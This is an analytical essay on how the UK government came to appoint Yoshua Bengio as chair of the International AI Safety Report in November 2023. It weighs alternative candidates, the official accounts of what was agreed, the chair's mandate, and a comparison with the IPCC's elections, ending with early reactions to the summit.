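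Bengio met the one requirement for leadership that Suleyman and Schmidt had stated, since he was a researcher and not a diplomat or, in the ordinary sense, a political appointee. Hundreds of other people also met it, but he had stronger links than most of them to earlier efforts of this kind. Officials looking for a chair would very probably have come across his name, but none of the published designs connects him with the UK's report before 2 November.

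## Who chose Bengio, and who else could have been chosen

Bengio was already advising the UK government when it asked him to chair the report. In September 2023 he had joined the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up that year to study the risks of frontier AI and soon turned into the AI Safety Institute. A senior official later told MPs that this was how he and his colleagues got to know Bengio. A minister and one of Sunak's representatives for the summit have also briefly described the appointment. The three accounts include one reason why officials wanted him, but not who first suggested him, when he was asked, or whether the UK considered anyone else.

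### The Taskforce's advisory board

The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field, since 2018, so he presumably knew many people in AI. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT.

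On 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report and named seven initial members of the board. Three worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, could advise on AI in medicine. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, an investor in start-ups and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. The two AI researchers were Bengio and Paul Christiano, a specialist in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) who had led a team at OpenAI.

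The board was meant to connect AI research with national security, because several of the risks touched on both. The progress report does not describe the board's meetings or any advice that Bengio gave. Officials looking for a scientific chair among their existing advisers would have found two AI researchers, Bengio and Christiano, among the board's initial members. Only Bengio had a Turing Award, and Christiano had worked for a company whose models the safety report would cover. All Taskforce appointments had to comply with DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy, so the department should have looked into Bengio's outside interests before it needed a chair.

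On 8 November, six days after the announcement, Emran Mian, DSIT's director general for digital technologies and telecoms, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the advisory board was "how we got to know Yoshua Bengio" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said this in passing, while answering a question about where the government would find experts, and he may have meant only the officials who worked on AI. Others in government could have known Bengio for longer through the Global Partnership on AI. Still, Mian had no obvious reason to misremember, and the dates fit his account.

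After Bengio's appointment, the Taskforce's successor staffed the secretariat of his report, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

### The people around the decision

Sunak chaired the summit with Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state in charge of DSIT, according to an earlier progress report from the AI Safety Institute. He was personally invested in the subject. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Clifford attributed much of what the UK did in 2023 to Sunak's belief that there was only a limited time to act. Sunak therefore probably at least approved the choice of chair, but he may or may not have thought of Bengio himself.

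Henry de Zoete was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024. He led the UK's approach to the summit and to setting up the AI Safety Institute, according to *Henry de Zoete*, his visiting fellow profile at the Oxford Martin School. Someone in that post would normally be close to such a decision, but the profile does not mention Bengio. The two men were later among the 30 co-authors of *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). This is evidence of a working connection in 2025, but not in 2023.

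Clifford's fellow representative was Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave for a fellowship at the Blavatnik School of Government in Oxford. Diplomats call such representatives "sherpas" because they negotiate before the leaders arrive. Clifford had joined the department only about ten weeks before the hearing, but according to TIME, he had already helped design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023. He was thus connected to both the team that knew Bengio and the team that needed a chair. The Frontier AI Taskforce presented his dual role as a sign of how closely the two efforts were coordinated.

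A suggestion from Hogarth's team could also have reached Sunak quickly through Ollie Ilott, the Taskforce's director, who had previously led the prime minister's domestic private office in Downing Street.

Most plausibly, someone in the Taskforce or the summit team proposed Bengio, then Clifford or a colleague sounded him out, and Donelan and Sunak approved. But this is inferred mostly from who held which job. Clifford is the only one of these people whose own words connect him with the effort to recruit Bengio, and even he said "the UK" and "we" rather than "I".

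### Clifford's and Donelan's accounts

Clifford gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee alongside Mian, two days before he left his post. Asked what the summit had accomplished, he said it was "an achievement for the UK to persuade Yoshua Bengio" to chair the report. Aaron Bell, a committee member, later asked whether the report would be out of date by the time 28 people had agreed on it. Clifford replied that the UK had been wary of relying on the new UN advisory body for the next summit because such processes usually take a long time. He said the UK wanted Bengio partly because Bengio "saw the urgency" and was willing to promise a result within six months.

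Donelan gave her account six months later, with the interim report. In the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, she said that when she "commissioned Professor Bengio", she told him the report had to reflect the importance of international cooperation in building scientific evidence about the risks.

The two accounts are compatible. Clifford described persuading Bengio, and Donelan described the formal commission that followed. It is probably usual for officials to find and persuade someone before a minister commissions them. Neither Clifford nor Donelan said whose idea it was to choose him.

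Clifford's account is closer to the events, and he gave it under questioning, but he was listing successes and had a reason to make this one sound hard-won. He was also imprecise about who would write the report. He told the MPs that a small secretariat would "physically type the report", whereas the government's statement of 2 November said a group of academics would write it. Donelan's sentence comes from a press release, and officials often draft such quotations for ministers, so it is rather poor evidence that she picked Bengio personally, though good evidence that her department regarded the commission as hers.

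It is also unclear how much persuading Bengio needed. At a Chatham House event a week before the summit, he gave his "plus one to an IPCC-like organisation" for AI risks and praised the UK for taking the lead. He wanted governments to begin with small steps they could carry out quickly, which describes the eventual report quite well. He also said that at the summit "we're going to try to encourage countries to invest in R&D" on safety. The "we" suggests he already saw himself as part of the effort, though his seat on the Taskforce's board would be enough to explain it. He agreed with the idea of the report, so the difficulty may have been his time, as Clifford described him to the committee as very busy.

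Bengio gave a different account again in his 2024 post about the interim report. He wrote that he had been "given the responsibility" of chairing it under an international mandate, but did not say who gave it to him. He also gave an interview in London the day after the announcement. *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports his fear that governments or companies might press him to water down his findings, but not how or when the UK had approached him.

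Other evidence helps narrow down when Bengio agreed. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, cited Bengio's selection as an example of Canadian leadership when he spoke to Hemmadi at Bletchley on 2 November, before Sunak's announcement. At least one other government therefore knew beforehand, if only by a few hours. Bengio could hardly have promised a report for a summit in six months before officials expected to hold one then. Clifford said the UK had pushed for and won the six-month interval, instead of the usual twelve. Bengio therefore probably gave his final agreement in October or the first days of November. An informal approach could have come at any time after he joined the board.

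The timetable of the second day also left the other governments no realistic opportunity to put forward a candidate of their own. Donelan chaired a session for ministers from all the participating countries, including China, while Sunak chaired a smaller meeting on security testing with allied countries and companies. Clifford said the report was the core output of Donelan's session. Sunak announced the chair that afternoon, so the UK must have had Bengio's consent before the ministers finished talking, and almost certainly before they started. The ministers may have discussed his name, and any of them could have objected.

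### Evidence of other candidates

Neither Clifford nor Mian named another candidate or mentioned a shortlist or an open competition. The committee asked them more than a hundred questions, but none about how the UK had chosen the chair. Donelan did not mention any other candidates in her statement either.

This is weak evidence that there were no other candidates. Governments seldom volunteer that someone turned them down, and witnesses rarely discuss a selection that nobody has asked about. Clifford could have said that "we wanted" Bengio for his sense of urgency whether or not the government had considered anyone else. Settling the question would take internal documents, such as the advice officials gave to Donelan or their letters to Bengio. Without them, any claim that the UK passed over a particular person, or that it never considered anyone else, is a guess.

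### How the alternatives compare

The comparison below is meant to assess whether the UK had other good options. It is an inference from public facts, and officials may not have considered any of these people or arrangements.

Four of the five criteria have some basis in Clifford's evidence. He stressed Bengio's Turing Award and his commitment to the deadline. He also thought it very important to have both China and the US on board. He said the UK had asked countries to nominate experts without "big commercial interests". It would be odd to hold the chair to a looser standard. Clifford did not list the fifth criterion, the candidate's declared view of AI risk, but it matters to anybody judging whether the choice was fair.

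| Option | Scientific standing | Independence from AI companies | Acceptability to China and the US | Availability within six months | Declared view of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Turing Award | University professor | Good: a Canadian with recent ties to Chinese scientists | Agreed to the deadline | Catastrophe possible; governments should act now |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Turing Award | Left Google in May 2023 | Probably good | Unknown | Close to Bengio's |
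| Yann LeCun | Turing Award | Worked for Meta | Uncertain | Unknown | Fears of catastrophe premature |
| Stuart Russell | Co-author of a standard textbook | University professor | Probably good | Unknown | Close to Bengio's, and held for longer |
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award | University dean | Good in China, doubtful in the US | Unknown | Signed the Ditchley Park statement |
| Co-chairs with opposed views | Depends on the pair | Depends on the pair | Possibly better than one chair | Harder | Both sides represented |
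| Election by governments | Depends on the winner | Depends on the winner | Best | Very unlikely | Unknown in advance |

Hinton was as famous a scientist as Bengio and had retired from Google, so he may have had more time. But he had worked at Google for a decade and left only six months before the summit. He also had less experience of running international groups than Bengio, who had just convened the Ditchley Park meeting, the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The series' website lists Hinton as a signatory of the later Beijing and Venice statements but not of the first one. As chair, Hinton would have been at least as worried about catastrophe as Bengio.

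Russell looks like the strongest individual alternative. He was British, had a university post, helped to convene the Ditchley Park meeting and had thought about loss of control for years. The Taskforce had already hired researchers with experience at his centre in Berkeley, so officials could have reached him as easily as they reached Bengio. But his long record on the subject could have counted against him. Sceptics already knew him for his warnings in *Human Compatible*, while Bengio had adopted a similar view only that year. A warning from Bengio was also harder to dismiss as the view of someone outside deep learning. Ministers may not have thought in these terms, and may simply have preferred a Turing Award winner.

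The main obstacle to choosing LeCun was his employer, Meta. Clifford told the MPs that open-source models had been among the most difficult subjects at the summit. Supporters thought that publishing models made them more transparent and prevented a few companies from holding all the power, while opponents thought it spread dangerous abilities irreversibly. Meta was the most prominent large company publishing its models, so LeCun would have been assessing his own employer's strategy. He would have brought a sceptical view that Hinton, Russell and Yao would not. But the UK could have found a sceptic without a company post, such as Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who later became one of the report's senior advisers. Narayanan was less famous than the three laureates, which would have been a real disadvantage for a report with no institution behind it, though perhaps not a decisive one.

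Yao would have been the boldest choice. Clifford told ChinaTalk that his talks in Beijing about the summit were like "pushing on an open door", and that the Chinese side was very keen for its academics to attend. But he also said that inviting China had not been universally popular in Britain, even in Sunak's own party. A chair from Tsinghua, a Chinese state university, would have added to that criticism, and the US government, which was restricting exports of advanced chips to China, would probably have objected. Yao was also best known for his work on the theory of computation, rather than on the kind of systems the report was to assess.

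The UK could get much of the benefit of a Chinese chair by choosing a Western one whom Chinese scientists trusted. Yao later called the interim report "timely and authoritative", and Yi Zeng, who sat on its advisory panel, said it had incorporated his major suggestions. Both comments appeared in the UK government's press release, which was unlikely to include criticism, so they are only modest evidence that Bengio was acceptable in China. LeCun or an unknown British academic would probably have started with less goodwill there.

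Pairing Bengio with a sceptic as co-chair would have dealt most directly with the concern about his opinions. Each could have stopped the other from presenting a contested view as settled or a common one as marginal. But the work would have taken longer, because two people who disagree about the most important question in a report have to negotiate every sentence on it. If they fail, somebody else must decide or the text must set out both positions. Setting out both would have been acceptable in a report whose purpose included showing where experts disagreed. Still, the report had to be written in six months, so officials had good reason to prefer one person who could settle the wording.

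The UN's scientific panel later had co-chairs. According to Mila, Bengio led its first report with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. This shows that he could share such a post, but his work with a journalist is weak evidence of how two scientists would get on if one feared catastrophe and the other thought the fear misplaced.

An election would have given the chair the clearest mandate. Nobody could have called the winner the host's choice, and governments that cared more about bias or inequality than about catastrophe could have backed a candidate who shared their priorities. But the deadline was again an obstacle. The advisory panel's members were presented only about fifteen weeks before the interim report, so a chair elected by the panel would have had at most that long to recruit writers and finish a draft. Ministers could have voted sooner, at Bletchley, but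 they would have needed nominations before they arrived.

As a compromise, the UK could have appointed Bengio for the first report and promised that the panel would elect his successor. This would have taken no extra time in 2023 and been consistent with the announcement, which covered only the first report.

Most of the eminent and independent people in the table had publicly warned about catastrophic risk. A government looking only for a famous scientist without company ties could therefore have chosen someone with those views without seeking them. But the table consists largely of people who were famous in 2023 for what they said about AI risk. Universities also employed many respected computer scientists who had taken no public side, and one of them might have been a less conspicuous and less disputed chair. To appoint one, the UK would have had to look beyond the Taskforce's advisory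 board and persuade that person to set aside other work for six months to take on a subject they had so far left alone.

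## What was agreed on 2 November 2023

On the second day of the summit, the ministers in Donelan's session agreed to support the report, while Sunak and the governments that officials called "like-minded" discussed the testing of AI models with companies.

### The two sessions

Sunak's session included ten states, the EU and ten AI developers, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The states were the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the French start-up Mistral. The participants agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for abilities that could threaten national security, safety or society. The governments also planned to build their own testing capacity and to share results where they safely could. The agreement was voluntary,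 and Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

China was not in that session, and Aaron Bell, a committee member, asked whether it had objected to the testing plan. Clifford said there had been no disagreement. He said the two sides had little to test together because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. He added that the UK had judged early on that it could not discuss such intrusive security testing with China. A Chinese minister attended Donelan's session, but China took no part in the day's public events.

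Nineteen of the states on the UK's list for the report were absent from Sunak's session, including China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. For these countries the report was the most concrete result of the day, so the UK had reason to want a chair they could all accept. Clifford described the plan as a "track 2" process, diplomats' term for contacts between experts who do not speak for their governments. He expected most nominees to be academics, and thought this would let all the countries take part on equal terms.

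The ministers met without the companies, so OpenAI, Google and the others had no formal part in agreeing on the report or its chair. Some may have heard about the plan beforehand.

### The Chair's statement and the other official accounts

The UK published the agreement as a "Statement by the Chair", meaning the UK as host. The statement was the UK's account of what the other governments had accepted, unlike the Bletchley Declaration, whose text the governments had agreed together. According to the statement, the countries represented at Bletchley "agreed to support the development of" the report, while the UK, as host, "commissioned" Bengio to chair it.

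Other official accounts divided the credit differently. Sunak described the result in his closing speech, and the government published a press release and a summit summary the same day. A week later, DSIT reported to MPs in a written statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023).

| Account | What the countries did | How Bengio got the post | What he was to chair or lead |
|---|---|---|---|
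| UK Government, Chair's statement | "agreed to support" the report | The UK commissioned him | The report |
| UK Government, press release | "agreed" that he would lead it | By agreement of the countries | "delivery" of the report |
| Sunak, closing speech | "agreed" to an expert panel and its report | He "agreed to chair" | "production of the inaugural report" |
| UK Government, summit summary | "welcomed the UK's initiative" | DSIT commissioned him | The "writing group" |
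| UK Parliament, statement of 9 November | "welcomed the UK's initiative" | The UK commissioned him | "delivery of the report" |

The press release gives the other countries the largest role, but mainly in the bullet points at the top. Further down, the UK Government wrote that these countries had "agreed to support" Bengio to lead the report, which is closer to the Chair's statement. Whoever wrote the bullet points may have been saving words. Mila, Bengio's own institute, used the narrower version in the headline of *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, and UK officials were still using it after the first full report came out in 2025.

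Most likely, the UK appointed Bengio and the other governments accepted a plan that already named him. Their acceptance had some value because it made it harder for them to object to his leadership later. But it doesn't show that they chose him, or that they would have picked him from a list.

The press release also carries comments from eight other governments and the European Commission's president. Most welcomed the UK's new AI Safety Institute, and none mentioned Bengio or the report. The release was mainly about testing, so the omission doesn't suggest reluctance, but it leaves the UK's account as the main evidence of what the others agreed.

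Sunak listed the report second among four achievements of the summit, after the Declaration and before the testing plan and the promise of further summits. He claimed more than the Chair's statement supports. He attributed the agreement to the whole international community, but it covered 29 states and the EU. He also said that every country had committed to nominate experts and that the UN secretary-general supported the plan.

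The UK Government publicly called Bengio "uniquely placed to lead this work" because he was the world's most-cited computer scientist, had founded Mila, and advised both the UK and the UN. It did not mention his views on AI risk, either as a qualification or as something the process would have to balance.

### Who could remove him, and for how long he was appointed

The UK alone had commissioned Bengio, so it could probably have ended the commission without the other countries' consent. It would presumably have needed that consent to replace him if they had appointed him jointly. Other governments could have protested or withdrawn their nominees. This is an inference from ordinary practice, because the UK's November announcements contained no rule on dismissal, resignation or length of service.

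Sunak had named a chair only for the "inaugural" report, though the word implied that more would follow. The Chair's statement also suggested a series, since the UK Government wanted to "sustain" a shared understanding as AI improved, which a single report could hardly do. But the government set only one publication date, and the countries had no promise about who would lead later reports.

The post outlasted the first report. In January 2025, the UK government extended Bengio's appointment and said it would keep the secretariat until the report had a suitable long-term international home. In a parliamentary answer that December, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, Murray (2025) listed the chair among the department's direct ministerial appointments, which ministers make without the usual regulated competition. Bengio's term ran from 29 January 2025 to 31 March 2026, at 26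 days a year.

This is the clearest evidence that a British minister could appoint the chair, though it concerns the later term, and the 2023 commission may have taken another form. The role also required surprisingly little time, one day a fortnight. Bengio may have worked far more than that, but the writers and staff must have done most of the work.

### Pay and interests

The UK did not say in November 2023 whether it would pay Bengio or what interests he had declared. No contract or fee for the first report has been found, and Bengio's entry in Murray's list gives no fee, so it is unclear whether he received one.

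According to Find a Tender, the UK's public procurement service, DSIT awarded Mila a contract without a competition for a later edition, "Delivery of the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report". This would be practical if people at Mila were doing much of the work. But it also gave the chair's institute a commercial relationship with the department that had appointed him, which is a good reason to publish the terms clearly.

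### The limits on the chair and the discretion he had

The strictest term was the ban on policy and regulatory recommendations. The report could describe evidence on whether licensing might reduce a risk, but it could not recommend licensing. The ban did not cover what Bengio said outside the report. In the press release announcing his appointment, he complained that there was "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public", and in his interview with Hemmadi the next day he repeated his call for a licensing regime.

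The UK also gave the report a "narrowly defined scope" covering the latest research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI models. This excluded the use of AI in hiring, policing or credit scoring, unless frontier models were involved. It also left little room for the benefits of AI, which von der Leyen had wanted an expert body to study.

The terms did not define what counted as a risk within that narrow scope, so Bengio could cite frontier models to justify a long chapter on either bias or extinction. The UK Government recorded that participants had singled out misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing, but that they disagreed on priorities. Clifford told MPs that he considered bias a safety issue, and that the taskforce had shown the summit a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

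Bengio was to summarise existing research, so he could not commission experiments to settle a dispute. But he was to summarise "the best" of it, and somebody had to decide which research that was. In a young field with many unreviewed papers, that judgement could matter more than the ban on new work. He was also to identify priorities for research, which is close to making recommendations, and he had strong opinions in this field. In October he had asked companies and governments to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. He could not repeat that demand in the report, but he could identify the safety problems that most needed work.

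The terms were vaguest about the supporting academics, who were to be a "diverse group" of "an appropriate number", with "the necessary variety of expertise". The UK Government did not say how many there would be, who would select them or what kind of diversity it meant. The chair's power to recruit them became explicit only in the procedures of February 2024.

The advisory panel was to consist of representatives from the countries at the summit and "other partner countries", so the UK could add members later. The statement gave the panel no vote on the report's text. Clifford expected Bengio to convene the panel, set its agenda and shape the result with the secretariat. By his account, the chair would control the discussion as well as the draft, but Clifford was speaking from memory and got other details of the arrangement slightly wrong.

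Providing the secretariat gave the UK some influence that the formal terms do not show. Staff who gather evidence, organise comments and prepare drafts can affect a report without overruling anybody. The UK Government called the report "independent", but did not explain how the chair would be protected from the government that supplied his staff, or who would decide if the two disagreed.

Finally, the report was due by the "next AI Safety Summit". South Korea was to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France a full one in person after a year. Asked whether the report was for the Korean meeting, Clifford replied, "I think that is the plan, yes." The deadline in Hemmadi's headline was also six months. The short deadline limited how much research the group could read and how long the panel could argue, but it also strengthened the chair, because there would be little time to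 reopen his decisions.

### How the IPCC elects its chair

Sunak cited the IPCC as his model, but Bengio was appointed, whereas the IPCC's members had elected their new chair three months before the summit.

Under the rules of the IPCC (2023), only member governments can nominate candidates. The secretariat must invite nominations for chair at least six months before the election. Each nominee submits a CV, which the secretariat publishes, and a form disclosing possible conflicts of interest. Each government at the session then has one vote in a secret ballot. A candidate needs more than half the valid votes to win. If nobody gets a majority, the two leading candidates go to a second ballot.

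Four people stood in Nairobi in July 2023, each nominated by their own country: Jim Skea of the UK, Thelma Krug of Brazil, Jean-Pascal van Ypersele of Belgium and Debra Roberts of South Africa. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–28 July 2023* (2023), from a service that covers UN environmental talks, gives the votes in the first round:

- Skea: 64
- Krug: 50
- van Ypersele: 24
- Roberts: 19

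Skea fell short of the 79 votes he needed out of 157 valid votes, so he went to a run-off with Krug. The IPCC (2023) announced that he won it by 90 votes to 69. He was a professor of sustainable energy at Imperial College London and had co-chaired one of the IPCC's three working groups, so the delegates had seen him do a similar job.

Appointment by the host was faster than a vote would have been. If the countries at Bletchley had started the IPCC's notice period on 2 November, they could not have voted before early May 2024. The interim report came out on 17 May.

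But most of that time goes on nominations rather than voting. The Nairobi delegates began voting for a chair on Wednesday morning and had moved on to the vice-chairs by the afternoon. They needed over 45 rounds in all, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, because they had to fill dozens of other posts and balance them between regions. About 30 governments choosing one person could have used a much shorter procedure. An election would perhaps have delayed the report by some weeks, rather than the six months that the IPCC's rules suggest.

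An elected chair also doesn't guarantee a prompt report. At a later IPCC session, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline*, governments talked for more than 30 hours past the scheduled end and still could not agree on when the next reports were due. The IPCC's members control its timetable, whereas the UK had set Bengio's deadline before he started.

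Skea had a stronger mandate to chair the IPCC than Bengio had to chair the AI report. Governments could compare Skea with three rivals and vote against him in secret, and 69 of them did so in the run-off. At Bletchley, the ministers could only accept or object to one name, in front of the host who had proposed it. Unanimous support under those conditions is less informative than a divided vote would have been. Countries that were not invited to Bletchley had no say, while the IPCC has 195 members.

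The election also had faults. Skea's 90 votes came from fewer than half of the members, because some were absent and others voted for Krug. The session ran into the early hours of Saturday, and many delegations, particularly from developing countries, had to leave before it ended. The vote for chair was over by then, but a formal right to vote is worth less to a government that cannot afford to keep its delegates there until the end.

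The comparison is closer on independence. An IPCC chair doesn't depend on one government for the post, and a committee reviews the candidates' disclosure forms before the vote. The chair serves one term unless the members allow a second, and so has little reason to court them for reappointment. If the chair resigns or cannot continue, a vice-chair takes over until the members elect a successor at their next session. Bengio depended on a single department for his appointment, his staff and any renewal, and the UK had published no plan for replacing him.

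On the other hand, a scientist can hardly become IPCC chair without a government's backing, and the rules discourage countries from nominating a foreigner without the consent of that person's own government. A scientist who openly criticises their own government may therefore never be nominated. Bengio did not need Canada to nominate him or other countries to vote for him, so he did not have to promise them anything. He was also not a British citizen or civil servant, which made it easier for him to disagree with the UK.

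The UK could have copied some of the IPCC's safeguards without holding an election or risking the six-month deadline. It could have published Bengio's declaration of interests, set a fixed term, and named a deputy or written a procedure for replacing him.

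## First reactions, November 2023

Few people commented publicly on Bengio's appointment as chair in the weeks after the summit. Most critics wrote about the summit or the idea of an IPCC for AI, and several had published before Sunak announced who would lead the report. Among the governments that had accepted the UK's plan, only Canada's seems to have publicly praised the choice.

### What governments said

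François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, treated the selection as a Canadian success. "Yoshua played a big role here," he told Hemmadi at Bletchley on 2 November, adding that Canada was "already front and centre when it comes to thought leadership". Bengio co-chaired the minister's advisory council on AI, and Mila was part of Canada's national AI strategy, so praise for Bengio also reflected well on Canadian policy. Champagne was not assessing whether Bengio would treat a disputed literature fairly. His comment in the UK's press release mentioned the expertise of Canada's AI institutes but did not mention Bengio.

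None of the other governments quoted in the UK Government's release mentioned Bengio. They said more about the new AI Safety Institute. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said it would work "in lockstep" with an American one, and Singapore agreed to help build tools for testing models. Germany was only "interestedly taking notice". Ministers could cooperate with an institute at once, while the report was still months away. The release has no comment from China or India. A Chinese vice-minister spoke at the summit and China took part in the ministers' session on the report, but neither government seems to have said anything in public about Bengio that week.

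In *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) called for independent researchers with the resources to evaluate AI's risks, who would be "free to call out those risks". Bengio had spent much of the year doing that. But she wanted scientists to test AI systems themselves, with public money and access to supercomputers, whereas Bengio's group would only review existing research. She described her IPCC idea as an earlier stage in her thinking and now proposed four pillars: independent science, testing standards, reporting of serious incidents, and a system of alerts. Her prepared text mentions neither Bengio nor the report, but she and Sunak discussed the need for a better global understanding of frontier AI that morning, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023).

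The UN secretary-general had his own expert body to promote. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, said that AI's risks demanded new solutions but not "new principles". UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) reports that he wanted global oversight to rest on the UN Charter and human rights. The UK government's *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023) records that Sunak welcomed the new UN advisory body and expected the summit's work to inform its recommendations. The UK was thus presenting the report as a contribution to the UN's work rather than a competitor, which made it easier for Guterres to support it whatever he thought of the chair.

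Governments that accepted the report without mentioning Bengio may have been content with the choice, indifferent to it, or just polite to the host. Nothing they said suggests that they saw his appointment as an endorsement of his warnings.

### Criticism of the summit

*U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reported Bengio's appointment in one sentence and quoted him briefly. None of the critics quoted in the article mentioned the appointment. Critics of the summit complained mostly about who was there and what they discussed. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group, spoke of "complete industry capture of this conversation" and feared rules that would entrench the largest companies. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why most of the civil society groups present were American or British.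 She said most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

Kak's complaint, if anything, supports choosing a chair from a university rather than from industry. Marda's applies more directly to the choice of Bengio, which the UK made without a published procedure, although she was speaking about the summit in general.

Yann LeCun's best-known attacks also came before the appointment. On 31 October, Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he had accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and "massive corporate lobbying". He thought they wanted regulation that would leave a few companies in control of AI. He also said talk of superintelligence wiping out humanity diverted attention from real and imminent harms,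 such as the exploitation of workers.

LeCun also mocked Sunak, writing on social media that the prime minister had caught the "Existential Fatalistic Risk from AI Delusion disease". ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?* quotes the post but dates it only to 2023. It says the summit he was criticising "was set to focus" on existential risks, so he presumably wrote the post before the summit opened.

The lobbying charge does not fit Bengio well. He ran no AI company, and he had called for licences and bans that would have been expensive for the companies LeCun named. The charge of diverting attention applies to him, because he was among the most prominent people warning about AI. He and LeCun had already argued in public over whether superhuman AI would be dangerous.

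LeCun was friendlier to the summit once he had attended it. *On the UK Summit* (2023), a long review by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes LeCun welcoming the AI Safety Institute, which he hoped would bring "hard data" to a field "rife with wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies". He was supporting new measurements, which Bengio's group could not make. If LeCun was right about the existing studies, a report that summarised them would have poor material. But an assessment is also supposed to judge how strong the evidence is, so a chair who was prepared to call a study weak could have met much of this complaint.

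### Whether catastrophic risk is a distraction

In his article of 3 November, Hemmadi wrote that some AI scholars saw warnings of catastrophe, such as Bengio's and Hinton's, as a distraction from bias, discrimination and job losses.

British academics had made similar points a week earlier, when Sunak spoke at the Royal Society and his government published a paper on the risks of frontier AI. The Science Media Centre collected their comments for journalists in *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. Mike Cook of King's College London said that "emotive claims" about terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction distracted people from "the AI risks that are happening right now". Kerry McInerney of Cambridge warned against pushing bias and misinformation aside as "mere 'social harms'". Gina Neff, also of Cambridge, said that the concerns most people cared about were "not on the table".

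Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath argued on technical grounds that the alarm was misplaced. Part of the fear came from "emergent abilities", skills that language models seemed to acquire without anyone programming them. If such skills appear unpredictably as models grow, a dangerous one might appear too. His group attributed these abilities to a combination of memory, skill with language and in-context learning (doing a task after seeing a few examples of it). On this account, the models had no hidden reasoning ability and were unlikely to gain one as they grew. He concluded that developers could release the models without fear of an existential threat.

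That conclusion goes further than the research behind it. Evidence about the language models of 2023 could weaken one argument for expecting sudden dangerous abilities, but it could not rule out danger from systems designed differently. Bengio's argument that people could lose control of AI did not depend on language models alone.

Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham disagreed with the other critics in the same collection. She said that the risks in the government's paper were "not over-hyped" and that, with emerging risks, "we can't afford to wait until we've seen evidence of harm". She agreed that governments were late in dealing with the harms AI was already doing, and saw this as a reason to start early on the extreme risks.

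At an event in London on 3 November, Bengio replied to the distraction argument by saying that governments should try to address both sets of issues. Scully (2023) gave a similar answer for the UK. His statement to the Commons as technology minister, *Thursday 9th November 2023*, recorded participants' view that work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing ones. Kanjun Qiu, a technology founder whom Mowshowitz quoted, gave a practical reason for this view: some measures, such as making infrastructure harder to attack, help against both kinds of harm.

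These replies show that governments can work on both, but not how they should divide their money and attention. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day of the summit, thought that this was the real dispute. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he described a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" among three groups at Bletchley:

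- "Doomers" fear that AI could end in human extinction. Martin's example was Stuart Russell.
- Optimists think the technology very beneficial and its dangers fairly mild. Martin put Meta here, represented by LeCun and Nick Clegg.
- "Securo-pragmatists", among whom Martin counted himself, see many separate problems, from disinformation and bias to cyberattacks and easier access to biological weapons, and think people can manage them.

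Martin conceded that even the most optimistic person would accept some monitoring of existential risk, but he worried about "the balance of finite effort". He pointed to his own field, where governments had warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11" ten or twenty years earlier. He argued that they had prepared for an attack that never came and given too little attention to flawed software that let criminals and hostile states steal data every day.

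The precedent supports caution about predictions of catastrophe, but less strongly than Martin suggests. A threat may fail to appear partly because people prepared for it, and one false alarm is weak evidence about a different technology. Martin also had a connection to the summit through Jonathan Black, one of Sunak's two representatives, who held a fellowship at the school where Martin taught.

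Martin did not discuss Bengio or the report, but his argument is relevant to both. A government can fund two programmes, but a report has limited space, and ministers will read only part of it. If securo-pragmatists are right that there is "no single such thing as AI safety", a report on the subject also needs authors who know about very different problems.

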